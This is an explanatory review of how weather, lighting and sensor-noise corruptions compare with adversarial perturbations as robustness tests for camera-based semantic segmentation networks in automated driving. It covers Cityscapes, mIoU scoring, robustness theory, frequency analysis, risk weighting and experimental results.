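# Weather, lighting and sensor noise versus adversarial perturbations as robustness tests for driving perception networks

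## What driving segmentation networks do and how they are tested

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems use neural networks for this, usually on images from a road-facing camera. Engineers train these networks on hand-labelled photographs, then score them on labelled photographs the networks have not seen. When the test photographs resemble the training ones, a high score is weak evidence that a network will work in fog, in darkness or with a failing sensor. Researchers have therefore built two kinds of harder test. Some add the effects of weather, poor light or sensor noise to the test images, while others use an optimiser to search for a small change to the image that makes the network fail. Both are called robustness tests, but it is unclear how much a manufacturer can learn from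 either about failures on real roads.

### From image to mask

The input is a colour image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as a function that turns this grid into a second grid of the same height and width. Each position in the second grid holds the probability that the pixel belongs to each class. Taking the most probable class at every pixel gives the segmentation mask. An image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels with 19 classes requires about 40 million probabilities per frame. ICNet, the lightweight network in the paper's experiments, processed 19 to 26 such frames a second, depending on the graphics processor.

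A mask holds only one label per pixel, so it gives no distances, and two pedestrians who overlap in the image form a single patch. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveys how vehicles use masks. The area marked as drivable feeds local path planning and collision avoidance, while lane markings and kerbs help the vehicle keep its lane and find its position on a map. The planner rarely uses the mask directly, because the mask is tied to the camera's perspective and can break a continuous lane into pieces. Many systems convert the mask, or the network's internal features, into a view from above.

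Newer designs that learn to drive from sensor input to trajectory still use segmentation. *RCT-AD* (2026) describes one with a small segmentation branch, whose training encourages the shared features to retain information about lanes, drivable areas and pedestrians. In simulation, driving policies can depend on segmentation much more directly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several learned policies that take segmentation images as input, including one that uses a stack of four consecutive frames of 84 by 168 pixels. A segmentation error that would be harmless in a vehicle where lidar or a map overrules it can therefore determine how another vehicle drives.

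### Cityscapes and its weather

Much of the research on driving segmentation uses the Cityscapes dataset. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*) recorded street scenes from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, and picked 5,000 frames from 27 of those cities for fine labelling. One image took more than an hour and a half to label and check. When two people labelled the same 30 images independently, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. The frames are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and the organisers withhold the test labels. Each city falls entirely within one of the three groups, so no test street appears in the training set. Of the 30 classes, 19 count towards the score.

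Cordts and colleagues deliberately left heavy rain and snow out of Cityscapes because they thought these conditions needed specialised methods and datasets. The Cityscapes *Dataset Overview* says the images were taken in daytime, from spring to autumn, in good or medium weather. A network trained only on these images has therefore seen no night scenes. It learns whatever visual regularity separates road from pavement in its training images. On dry streets in daylight, it can rely on the brightness and texture of the asphalt, but both are different when the asphalt is wet and lit by headlights.

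Even within this mild range, the difference in light between cloudy and sunny days affects scores. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and scored it on different slices of the test set. City size and location changed the score by less than 1.5 percentage points. Images from the end of the year scored 3.8 points higher than the whole test set, and the team suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. A second check supported this, with the score rising by 4.5 points on images from cold, cloudy days and falling by 0.9 on warm, sunny ones. Five hundred images is a small training set, and a network trained on more might be steadier.

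Differences between cameras are another problem. Cordts and colleagues adjusted the tones of each Cityscapes image separately to make labelling easier, and they concede that the results look less realistic. A production car with a different sensor and image processing will produce different images of the same street. A new location need not be a problem, however. Cordts and colleagues tested a Cityscapes-trained network, without further training, on CamVid, a set of street scenes from Cambridge. Its average recall (the share of each class's pixels that the network finds, averaged over classes) was 72.6%, compared with 62.9% for the best earlier result.

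### Scoring a mask

The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class. It can be high even when the network misses a small object. For example, if 990 of 1,000 pixels are road and 10 are a pedestrian, a network that labels them all road has a pixel accuracy of 99% without detecting any of the pedestrian's pixels.

Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, was meant to be harder to fool. For each class it divides the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that either the network or the human labeller gave to that class:

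IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) are pixels of the class that the network labeled correctly, FP (false positives) are pixels that it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) are pixels of the class that it missed. In the example, road has 990 true positives, 10 false positives and no false negatives, so its IoU is 990/1,000, or 99%. The pedestrian class has no true positives and 10 false negatives, so its IoU is zero. The mean IoU of the two classes is 49.5%.

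The loss of the pedestrian is much easier to overlook with 19 classes than with two. Cityscapes publishes results for each class, and FCN-8s, an early convolutional network, scores 97.4% on road, 77.1% on person and 35.3% on truck, with a mean of 65.3% across all classes. If FCN-8s missed every pedestrian in the test set, its mean would fall by roughly 4 points. This is about the gap between FCN-8s and FCN-32s, a version of the same network with coarser output, and it would not look alarming in a results table. Cityscapes also adds up pixel counts over the whole test set before calculating each class's score, so missing one child in one image barely changes the result.

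Because the measure favours large objects, Cordts and colleagues proposed a variant for people and vehicles that gives more weight to the pixels of small instances, so that a distant cyclist counts as much as a near one. FCN-8s scores 41.7% on this variant. Most later robustness studies still report plain mIoU. The choice may not matter much for comparing networks, since *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models, found that mIoU, pixel accuracy and class-averaged accuracy were strongly correlated. However, a correlation across models doesn't show whether a particular network misses pedestrians.

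Clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, has risen. The best network in the original Cityscapes paper reached 67.1% on the test set. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO26 networks, lists scores of up to 83.6% on the validation images.

### Two ways to alter a test image

An environmental corruption is an image change that weather, lighting, optics or the sensor might cause, chosen without regard to the network under test. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) used software to add fog at five strengths to the Cityscapes validation images, and tested every network on the same fog. The fog doesn't change what is in the scene, so the human labels still apply and the loss of accuracy is easy to measure. For DeepLabv3+, a widely used convolutional network, the version most accurate on clean images fell from 78.6% mIoU on those images to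 an average of 64.1% across the five fog strengths.

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular network fail, usually within a fixed limit, called the budget, on how much any pixel value may change. In an example with ICNet, Bär and colleagues took the network's own mask of a street with pedestrians and replaced every pedestrian pixel with the nearest other class. They then used the network's gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the output, to alter the photograph step by step until ICNet produced the false mask. With a budget of 10 grey levels, the altered photograph looks almost the same to a person, but the pedestrians disappear from the output while the other classes stay where they were. This is a single image and doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that an attacker can choose which error the network makes, whereas errors caused by fog are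 not chosen by anyone.

Fog of a given strength is one sample of the conditions a car might encounter, and a network's average performance over many such samples describes how it typically performs. An adversarial attack uses an optimiser to search for the image on which the network performs worst, within a set limit on the size of the perturbation, however unlikely that image is to occur by chance.

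### Two network designs

A network's architecture partly determines how much an altered image degrades its output. Nearly all current segmentation networks have a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and another part that turns those features into a mask. The backbone usually follows one of two designs.

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image. Each filter combines a pixel with its neighbours, and the next layer does the same with those results, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. DeepLabv3+ needs fewer layers to do this because it uses filters that skip pixels and so cover a wider area. It also passes fine detail from early layers directly to the end of the network to sharpen the outlines.

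A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on the others, near or far, with weights that depend on the content. Some versions restrict this to a window to save computation. The patches are a handicap for segmentation, which needs an answer at every pixel. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large family of pretrained backbones, calls the coarseness of 16-pixel patches a fundamental problem for such tasks. An experiment by Cordts and colleagues gives an idea of how much this coarseness can lower the score. They shrank the correct labels by a factor of 16, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it were a prediction. It scored 84.6%, and the blur was the only source of error. Transformer systems for segmentation therefore add components to recover the detail.

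Transformers also need more computation. At 512 by 512 pixels, the mid-sized transformer in the *DINOv3* family uses 216 billion operations per image, compared with 81 billion for a convolutional network with about the same number of parameters. This is a reason to use convolutional networks on a car's hardware, even if transformers do better in robustness tests. Some networks combine the two designs. Mask2Former, a common segmentation method, works with either kind of backbone, so "transformer" in a robustness study often describes only the backbone.

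### What it means to predict a failure

A claim that a test set "predicts real-world failure" can mean that it ranks networks correctly, that it forecasts how far a network's score will drop, or that it identifies the scenes where the network will fail. A test set can do one of these much better than another, as results in *Semantic Prism* show. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored six Cityscapes-trained networks on the Cityscapes validation images and then, without retraining, on ACDC, a set of labelled photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

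| Network | Cityscapes mIoU (%) | ACDC mIoU (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 79.1 | 51.2 | 27.9 |
| Mask2Former | 77.9 | 49.7 | 28.2 |
| GSS | 75.0 | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| DDPS | 74.2 | 48.4 | 25.8 |
| Semantic Prism | 72.1 | 46.9 | 25.2 |
| SegFormer | 71.1 | 46.5 | 24.7 |

Ranking the six networks by the Cityscapes column alone would put 12 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order for bad weather. That is a decent result for a test with no bad weather in it, though six networks is a small sample. All three mistakes involve GSS, a network that generates its mask as a colour image, which falls from third place to last. Rankings do not always carry over even between sets of clean images. Cordts and colleagues found that FCN-8s came third on Cityscapes, though it was last among the methods they compared on the general-purpose PASCAL VOC dataset.

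The size of the drop is harder to predict. Five of the networks lose between 24.7 and 28.2 points. Assuming the same loss for GSS would have predicted a score of about 49% on ACDC, but it scored 37%. A test can also rank networks correctly without predicting their scores. Simulated fog that lowers scores half as much as real fog may still rank every network correctly, and an adversarial test could in principle do so without resembling any weather.

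Cai and colleagues tested whether a network's uncertainty identifies the pixels it gets wrong. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one; guessing gives 0.5. DDP's AUROC falls from 0.94 on Cityscapes to 0.71 on ACDC, while Mask2Former's falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. DDP had the highest mIoU in bad weather but was much worse than Mask2Former at flagging its own mistakes there. This test scores individual pixels rather than whole scenes, and many wrong pixels lie along the edges of objects, where they may do no harm.

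Each sense of prediction needs different evidence. Testing a predicted ranking requires scores for many networks on both the test set and real photographs, and only the order has to agree. Most large benchmarks rank networks, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* justifies its use of generic attacks on object detectors by arguing that relative performance is what matters. Testing a forecast of the drop in performance requires the absolute scores to agree, so the strength of the simulated fog or noise must match conditions that cars actually meet. Predicting which scenes will fail requires results for each image, and ultimately records of what vehicles did on the road, because an average over 500 pictures does not show in which of them the network missed a pedestrian.

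## Theory: average-case and worst-case robustness

### The two definitions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave formal definitions of average-case and worst-case robustness for image classifiers, networks that give a whole image one label. The definitions carry over to segmentation if a score replaces the single right or wrong answer. Let f be the network, x an image, y its human labels, and s(f(x), y) the pixel accuracy. Average-case accuracy is then

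Average = E[ s(f(c(x)), y) ], with c drawn from C and (x, y) from D

where E is the expected value, D the distribution of ordinary images and C a distribution of corruptions that does not depend on f. Worst-case accuracy at a budget ε is

Worst(ε) = E[ min s(f(x + δ), y) ], with the minimum taken over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the change added to the image and ‖δ‖ is its size. The minimum stands inside the expectation, so an attacker can choose a new δ for every image and every network. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this per-image form: an image passes if no error lies within ε of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside, so that a single δ has to work on all images at once, which is harder for the attacker. The attack on ICNet described earlier computed δ for one photograph, so the per-image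 form fits it better.

mIoU is not an average of per-image scores, but the contrast between a mean and a minimum is the same.

### Norms

The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and most budgets quoted in grey levels use it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some attacks use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, or ℓ0, which is the number of altered values and suits an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

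Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. A Cityscapes image has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,291,456 values, here scaled from 0 (black) to 1. Turning one white pixel black is the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm, but its ℓ2 length is only 1.7. Raising every value by one grey level out of 255 is invisible and has an ℓ∞ size of 0.004, but its ℓ2 length is 9.8. An ℓ∞ budget of 10 grey levels, as in the ICNet example, allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 98.

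### From random noise to the decision boundary

Ford and colleagues argue that a network that makes errors in random noise should be expected to have adversarial examples. For a single decision, such as whether to label a pixel as pedestrian, the images the network gets wrong form an error set, and the edge of that set is the decision boundary. If the network is linear, the boundary is flat.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to each of the n values in the image. The length of the noise is close to σ√n. For the road image with σ = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 2,508, or about 251. Most of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. Only the component pointing straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and this component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If the boundary is at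 distance d, the error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds d:

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a perturbation about a thousandth as long as the noise. Ford and colleagues work the same example for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, where the noise has a length of 5.5, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. That distance is the same in both cases, and the ratio is higher for the larger image only because its noise is longer.

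A perturbation of length 0.23 spread evenly over 6.3 million values changes each by about a fortieth of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The network can still be fooled, because if the linear model gives all values equal weight, shifting 2.4% of them by one grey level in the right direction is enough.

Reducing the error rate under noise moves the boundary surprisingly little. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the boundary grows only from 0.23 to 0.48. A boundary at distance 1 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³ under the same noise.

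Neural networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a step in a random direction must still be about √n times as long as the shortest path to the boundary, provided the boundary is only gently curved. If an attacker can search only a random subset of m directions, the factor is √(n/m). With 1% of the directions available, the attacker needs ten times the shortest distance, or 2.3 in the road example, which is still far less than 251.

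But the curvature condition becomes very strict for large images. It requires that a ball of a certain radius fit against the boundary on either side. With the numbers above, that radius exceeds 7 million, while the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is only 2,508. For a high-resolution road scene, the proof therefore covers only boundaries that are nearly flat, so the evidence for real networks has to come from experiments.

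Fawzi and colleagues found their estimates accurate for several image classifiers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate on each test image, then used a gradient-based search to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to the flat-boundary model's prediction, but individual images can differ noticeably. For a photograph of a panda, the model predicted that the nearest point classified as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024. Neither team tested segmentation networks.

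Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the network. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. That set could be all the images on which a segmentation network misses a given pedestrian. If noise with σ = 0.1 makes the network miss the pedestrian 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy images are within about 0.23 of one on which it does. The theorem gives no such distance for the clean photograph.

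For sensor noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the two tests therefore partly measure the same thing, so a network's score on one should help predict its score on the other. But there are exceptions. Ford and colleagues describe a handwritten-digit network that adversarial training had made resistant to small perturbations without improving its resistance to noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

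### Why the link breaks for fog, darkness and snow

Suppose that dusk darkens every value in the road image by 0.1. This change has length 251, the same as the noise. Unlike noise, which points in a new random direction each time, uniform darkening always points in the same direction. In the linear model, it moves the image toward the error set by 251 times the cosine of the angle between the darkening and the shortest path to that set. A cosine above 0.0009 produces an error, but at a cosine of zero no amount of darkening does. The error rate in noise gives the distance to the boundary, but neither it nor a successful attack with a small budget gives this angle.

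Weather also changes images by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. Fog that lifts a dark car bonnet from grey level 50 to 150 changes those pixels by ten times the limit in the ICNet example. A guarantee for changes of up to 10 levels doesn't cover this, and a decision boundary that looks flat close to the clean image may bend a great deal over such a distance. Snow can also hide part of a pedestrian completely, and no network can recover what is covered. A small perturbation leaves the pedestrian visible, so a perfect network would still get the label right.

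In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that typical synthetic corruptions on CIFAR-10 were about ten times as large as the ℓ2 budget of 0.1 used in their adversarial training. They think something like the noise argument may still apply to many of these corruptions, but they call the situation more complex. Fog and low contrast were exceptions in their results and in those of Ford and colleagues.

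### Frequency analysis

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for a property that separates fog from noise. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up fine texture and sharp edges. For each of the 15 synthetic corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images, the team subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and measured how much of each wave the difference contained. Random noise contained all frequencies about equally, while fog and contrast changes were concentrated in the low frequencies, where natural images also have most of their content.

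To map the frequencies to which a network is sensitive, they then added a single wave with an ℓ2 length of 4 to 1,000 test images and repeated this for every frequency. An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations were much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the lowest ones. When they added random noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

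A possible explanation is that networks rely on fine detail that people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only the high frequencies. The images looked almost blank, yet accuracy was still about 50%. Noise destroys this fine detail, so a network trained with noise learns to depend more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog alters.

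The frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the network. Those that Yin and colleagues computed were spread over all frequencies for the ordinary network and concentrated in the low ones for the adversarially trained network. An attack exploits whatever weakness the network has, so two networks with the same adversarial score may have failed on quite different kinds of image change.

Frequency doesn't explain everything about fog either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Accuracy in fog fell at all five severities, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest, though the training should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. The spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, and fog has a spatial structure that random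 noise lacks. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss, but not the low frequencies that hold most of the picture.

These maps also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that sensitivity depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. A map for a CIFAR-10 classifier is therefore weak evidence about a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

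### From test scores to failures in use

If the conditions a vehicle meets are sorted into classes that do not overlap, its overall failure rate is

Failure rate in use = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

where P(c) is the share of driving that takes place in condition c, and P(failure | c) is the failure rate in that condition. A corruption test can estimate the second factor, if the simulated condition is realistic and the score counts the failure of interest, such as a missed pedestrian. The first factor has to come from somewhere else.

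The table gives an invented example of the percentage of scenes in which each of two networks misses a pedestrian.

| Condition | Share of driving (%) | Network A misses (%) | Network B misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dry night | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Rain | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Dense fog | 1 | 20 | 8 |

The unweighted average miss rate over the four conditions is 5.5% for A and 3.5% for B, so B looks better. When each condition is weighted by its share of driving, A misses a pedestrian in 56 of 10,000 scenes and B in 113, so A is better. On a foggier route, with 10% fog, 15% dry night, 9% rain and 66% dry daylight, the same two networks miss a pedestrian in 231 (A) and 165 (B) of 10,000 scenes, so B is better again.

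Every corruption average contains weights like these, even if nobody chose them. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition uses weights that approximate how often corruptions occur in the real world. Their benchmark uses 15 corruption types at five severities. It divides each type's errors by those of an older network and averages the 15 results equally, so dense fog counts as much as light fog within its type, and fog counts as much as image compression. Overlapping corruptions distort the weights further, because a benchmark with several overlapping kinds of noise in effect counts noise several times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) treats two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other.

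Safety engineers use a longer version of the same formula. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) derives it for ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. In this version, the probability of harm is at most a sum over chains of events. Each term multiplies the probability of a triggering condition, such as fog, by the probabilities that it leads to hazardous behaviour, that the behaviour occurs in a scene where it is dangerous, and that injury results. A segmentation test helps estimate only part of the second factor, because lidar or slowing down may keep a segmentation error from causing hazardous behaviour.

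Putze and colleagues point out that all of these probabilities depend on the system, including how often it meets a condition. A vehicle that drives mostly on motorways will meet more lorries, and one designed not to drive in fog will meet less fog. The factors also depend on one another. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for the dependence between traffic scenarios and triggering conditions. For example, pedestrians may behave differently in heavy rain, so multiplying the share of rainy hours by the share of scenes with pedestrians can give the wrong answer. The shares are also hard to obtain. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) concludes that supplying them would require using weather records, crash data and road maintenance reports in quite new ways.

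A worst-case score has no place for P(c). It records whether any failure exists within the budget, so a scene in which half of the permitted changes cause an error gets the same result as a scene in which one in a billion does. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, recommends measuring the proportion instead:

PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), with x′ drawn at random from within distance γ of x

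Zhao connects worst-case robustness with security, and the proportion of perturbations that cause errors with safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method based on a similar compromise, which requires robustness to most perturbations rather than all. Little work has applied either idea to weather. Of the 15 papers Zhao lists on measuring such proportions, 12 use random noise within a norm limit and none deals with segmentation.

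The proportion describes a network's behaviour around only one image, and the images need weights too. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells, estimate the network's robustness in each, and weight the cells by the operational profile, a statistical description of the inputs expected in use. This gives a probability of error per input, with a confidence level. A companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), argues that searching for adversarial examples without using this profile is likely to waste effort on inputs that rarely occur.

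### The worst-case score as a bound

The lack of weights is also the main advantage of worst-case testing. If no change within the budget causes an error, it does not matter how often each one occurs. This helps because nobody knows the true distribution of sensor faults over a car's lifetime, and a worst-case bound holds for every distribution of changes within the budget.

Adversarial search can find failures that are too rare for random tests to reveal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a search directed at failures may find it. Road tests face the same difficulty. Putze and colleagues discuss an example in ISO 21448 of a hazardous behaviour that must occur less than once in a million hours. Under the example's assumptions, showing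 this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without an occurrence. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) concludes that a system that withstands a powerful adversary is very unlikely to fail under unforeseen random conditions.

That conclusion holds only for conditions inside the budget. For a disturbance that adds some δ to a scene, the bound is

P(failure) ≤ P(an error lies within ε of the scene) + P(‖δ‖ > ε)

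Fog nearly always exceeds the budget, so the second term is close to 1 and the bound is true but useless. The same can happen with mild sensor noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 grey levels is hardly visible, but in an image with 6.3 million values it changes about 400 of them by more than an ℓ∞ limit of 10 levels. At 1.5 grey levels, practically every image stays within the limit and the guarantee applies.

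The first term is also difficult to establish. An attack can prove that an error exists but not that there are none, because a failed attack may have missed one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about language models, and it applies to segmentation too. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas a safety argument requires a lower bound. A lower bound takes a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change, and Ford and colleagues note that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard for each test image, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They also wrote in 2019 that they knew of only one paper, among hundreds proposing defences, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

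The definition of worst-case robustness allows a search over more than small pixel changes. An optimiser could search a simulator's settings for fog density, sun height and headlight strength. A proof of robustness over that whole range would hold however often each combination occurs, but it would apply to real fog only if the simulator could produce the pixel values that a camera records in real fog.

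## Experiments with simulated weather, lighting and sensor noise

Most robustness tests use a short program, much simpler than a driving simulator, to add noise, blur, snow or fog to labelled photographs. This makes the loss of accuracy easy to measure, but a camera on a real car might never record such images.

### The 15 common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their suite of 15 corruptions for ImageNet classifiers, and other researchers later applied it to road scenes.

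| Group | Corruptions and what they stand for |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the random arrival of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards an object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice on the lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

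Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every test image. Severity sets parameters specific to the corruption, such as the standard deviation of Gaussian noise or the file quality in JPEG compression, so fog at severity 3 and blur at severity 3 have no common unit. The suite does not include rain or night. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the suite is meant to measure how networks cope with image changes they have not seen.

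### How the program makes noise, brightness and snow

The Python package yamle includes an adapted copy of the suite's code and uses the settings below for all but very small images.

For Gaussian noise, the program scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds the noise and clips the results to that range. The standard deviation is 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, or 20 and 97 grey levels out of 255. The noise at the mildest setting is eight times as strong as the barely visible noise of 2.5 grey levels in the earlier example.

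Shot noise simulates a sensor that counts photons. The program multiplies each pixel value by a number c, draws a random count with that average from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent random arrivals), and divides the count by c. At severity 1, c is 60, so a mid-grey value of 0.5 has an expected count of 30, and the resulting pixel value has a standard deviation of √30/60, or about 0.09. At severity 5, c is 3. The expected count for the same grey falls to 1.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.41, and every colour value in the image takes one of four levels.

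The brightness corruption adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's value channel, which is the largest of its three colour values. At severity 5, every pixel that started at or above half the maximum value reaches the maximum. No setting darkens the image, so the corruption tests robustness to overexposure but not to dusk.

Simulating snow takes more steps. The program draws a random number for every pixel, enlarges the pattern so that specks grow into flakes, and deletes everything below a threshold. It blurs the remaining flakes in a direction within 45 degrees of vertical, blends the photograph with a pale grey version of itself, and adds the flakes and an upside-down copy of them to the image. The flakes have the same range of sizes in front of near and distant cars. The program doesn't add snow to the road surface, where real snow would hide kerbs and lane markings.

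### Fog with and without distance

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes with the standard optical model for daytime fog:

observed colour = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here "scene" is the colour in clear air, and "airlight" is the colour of the light the fog scatters towards the camera. The distance d is in metres, β sets the fog's density, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. For β = 0.02, t is exp(−1) = 0.37 at 50 metres and exp(−2) = 0.14 at 100 metres. If a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it differ by 100 grey levels in clear air, in this fog they differ by 82 at 10 metres, 37 at 50 metres and 14 at 100 metres.

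Visibility, the distance at which t falls to 0.05, equals 2.996/β, or about 150 metres in this example. Fog by definition means visibility below one kilometre, so β must be at least 0.003.

The model needs a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes provides estimates from a pair of cameras, but the estimates contain errors and large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough reliable depth values. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a reliable patch that was nearby and similar in colour. They used the completed depth map to calculate the distance to the camera and then t, which they smoothed so that its edges followed those in the photograph. The resulting dataset is called Foggy Cityscapes.

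The fog in the common-corruptions suite uses no distances. The program generates a random cloud pattern, adds c times this pattern to the photograph and rescales the result. For a photograph whose brightest value is 1, this amounts to

observed colour = scene × t + cloud pattern × (1 − t), with t = 1/(1 + c)

The equation has the same form, but t is now the same at every pixel, falling from 0.40 at severity 1 to 0.25 at severity 5. In the depth-based fog with β = 0.02, t is 0.40 for an object 46 metres away. The suite's lightest fog therefore obscures the road directly in front of the bonnet as much as real fog of that density would obscure a car 46 metres ahead. A lorry at 200 metres, which should have almost vanished (t = 0.02), keeps 40% of its contrast. A network could do well on this fog and still miss distant vehicles in real fog, or do badly because it hazes nearby objects that real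 fog would leave clear.

### Early experiments on Cityscapes

The fog results for DeepLabv3+ described earlier are part of a much larger study by Kamann and Rother. They applied 19 corruptions, most of them from Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, to Cityscapes and two general-purpose datasets, and tested each network on almost 400,000 images. All networks had trained only on clean images. The table shows the mIoU (%) of three of them on Cityscapes. DeepLabv3+ uses its most accurate backbone, and GSCNN was the most accurate network on clean images.

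| Corruption | DeepLabv3+ | GSCNN | ICNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| Simulated lens blur | 76.4 | 80.3 | 65.2 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 75.9 | 41.0 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 67.9 | 27.3 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 58.4 | 44.6 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| Frost | 20.2 | 32.6 | 11.0 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

The scores are averages over the severity levels. For noise, Kamann and Rother averaged only the three mildest levels because noise lowered the scores so much, and two of these three networks still scored lowest on noise. GSCNN was the best of all 12 networks in fog and the worst in Gaussian noise, so a good score on one corruption does not guarantee a good score on another.

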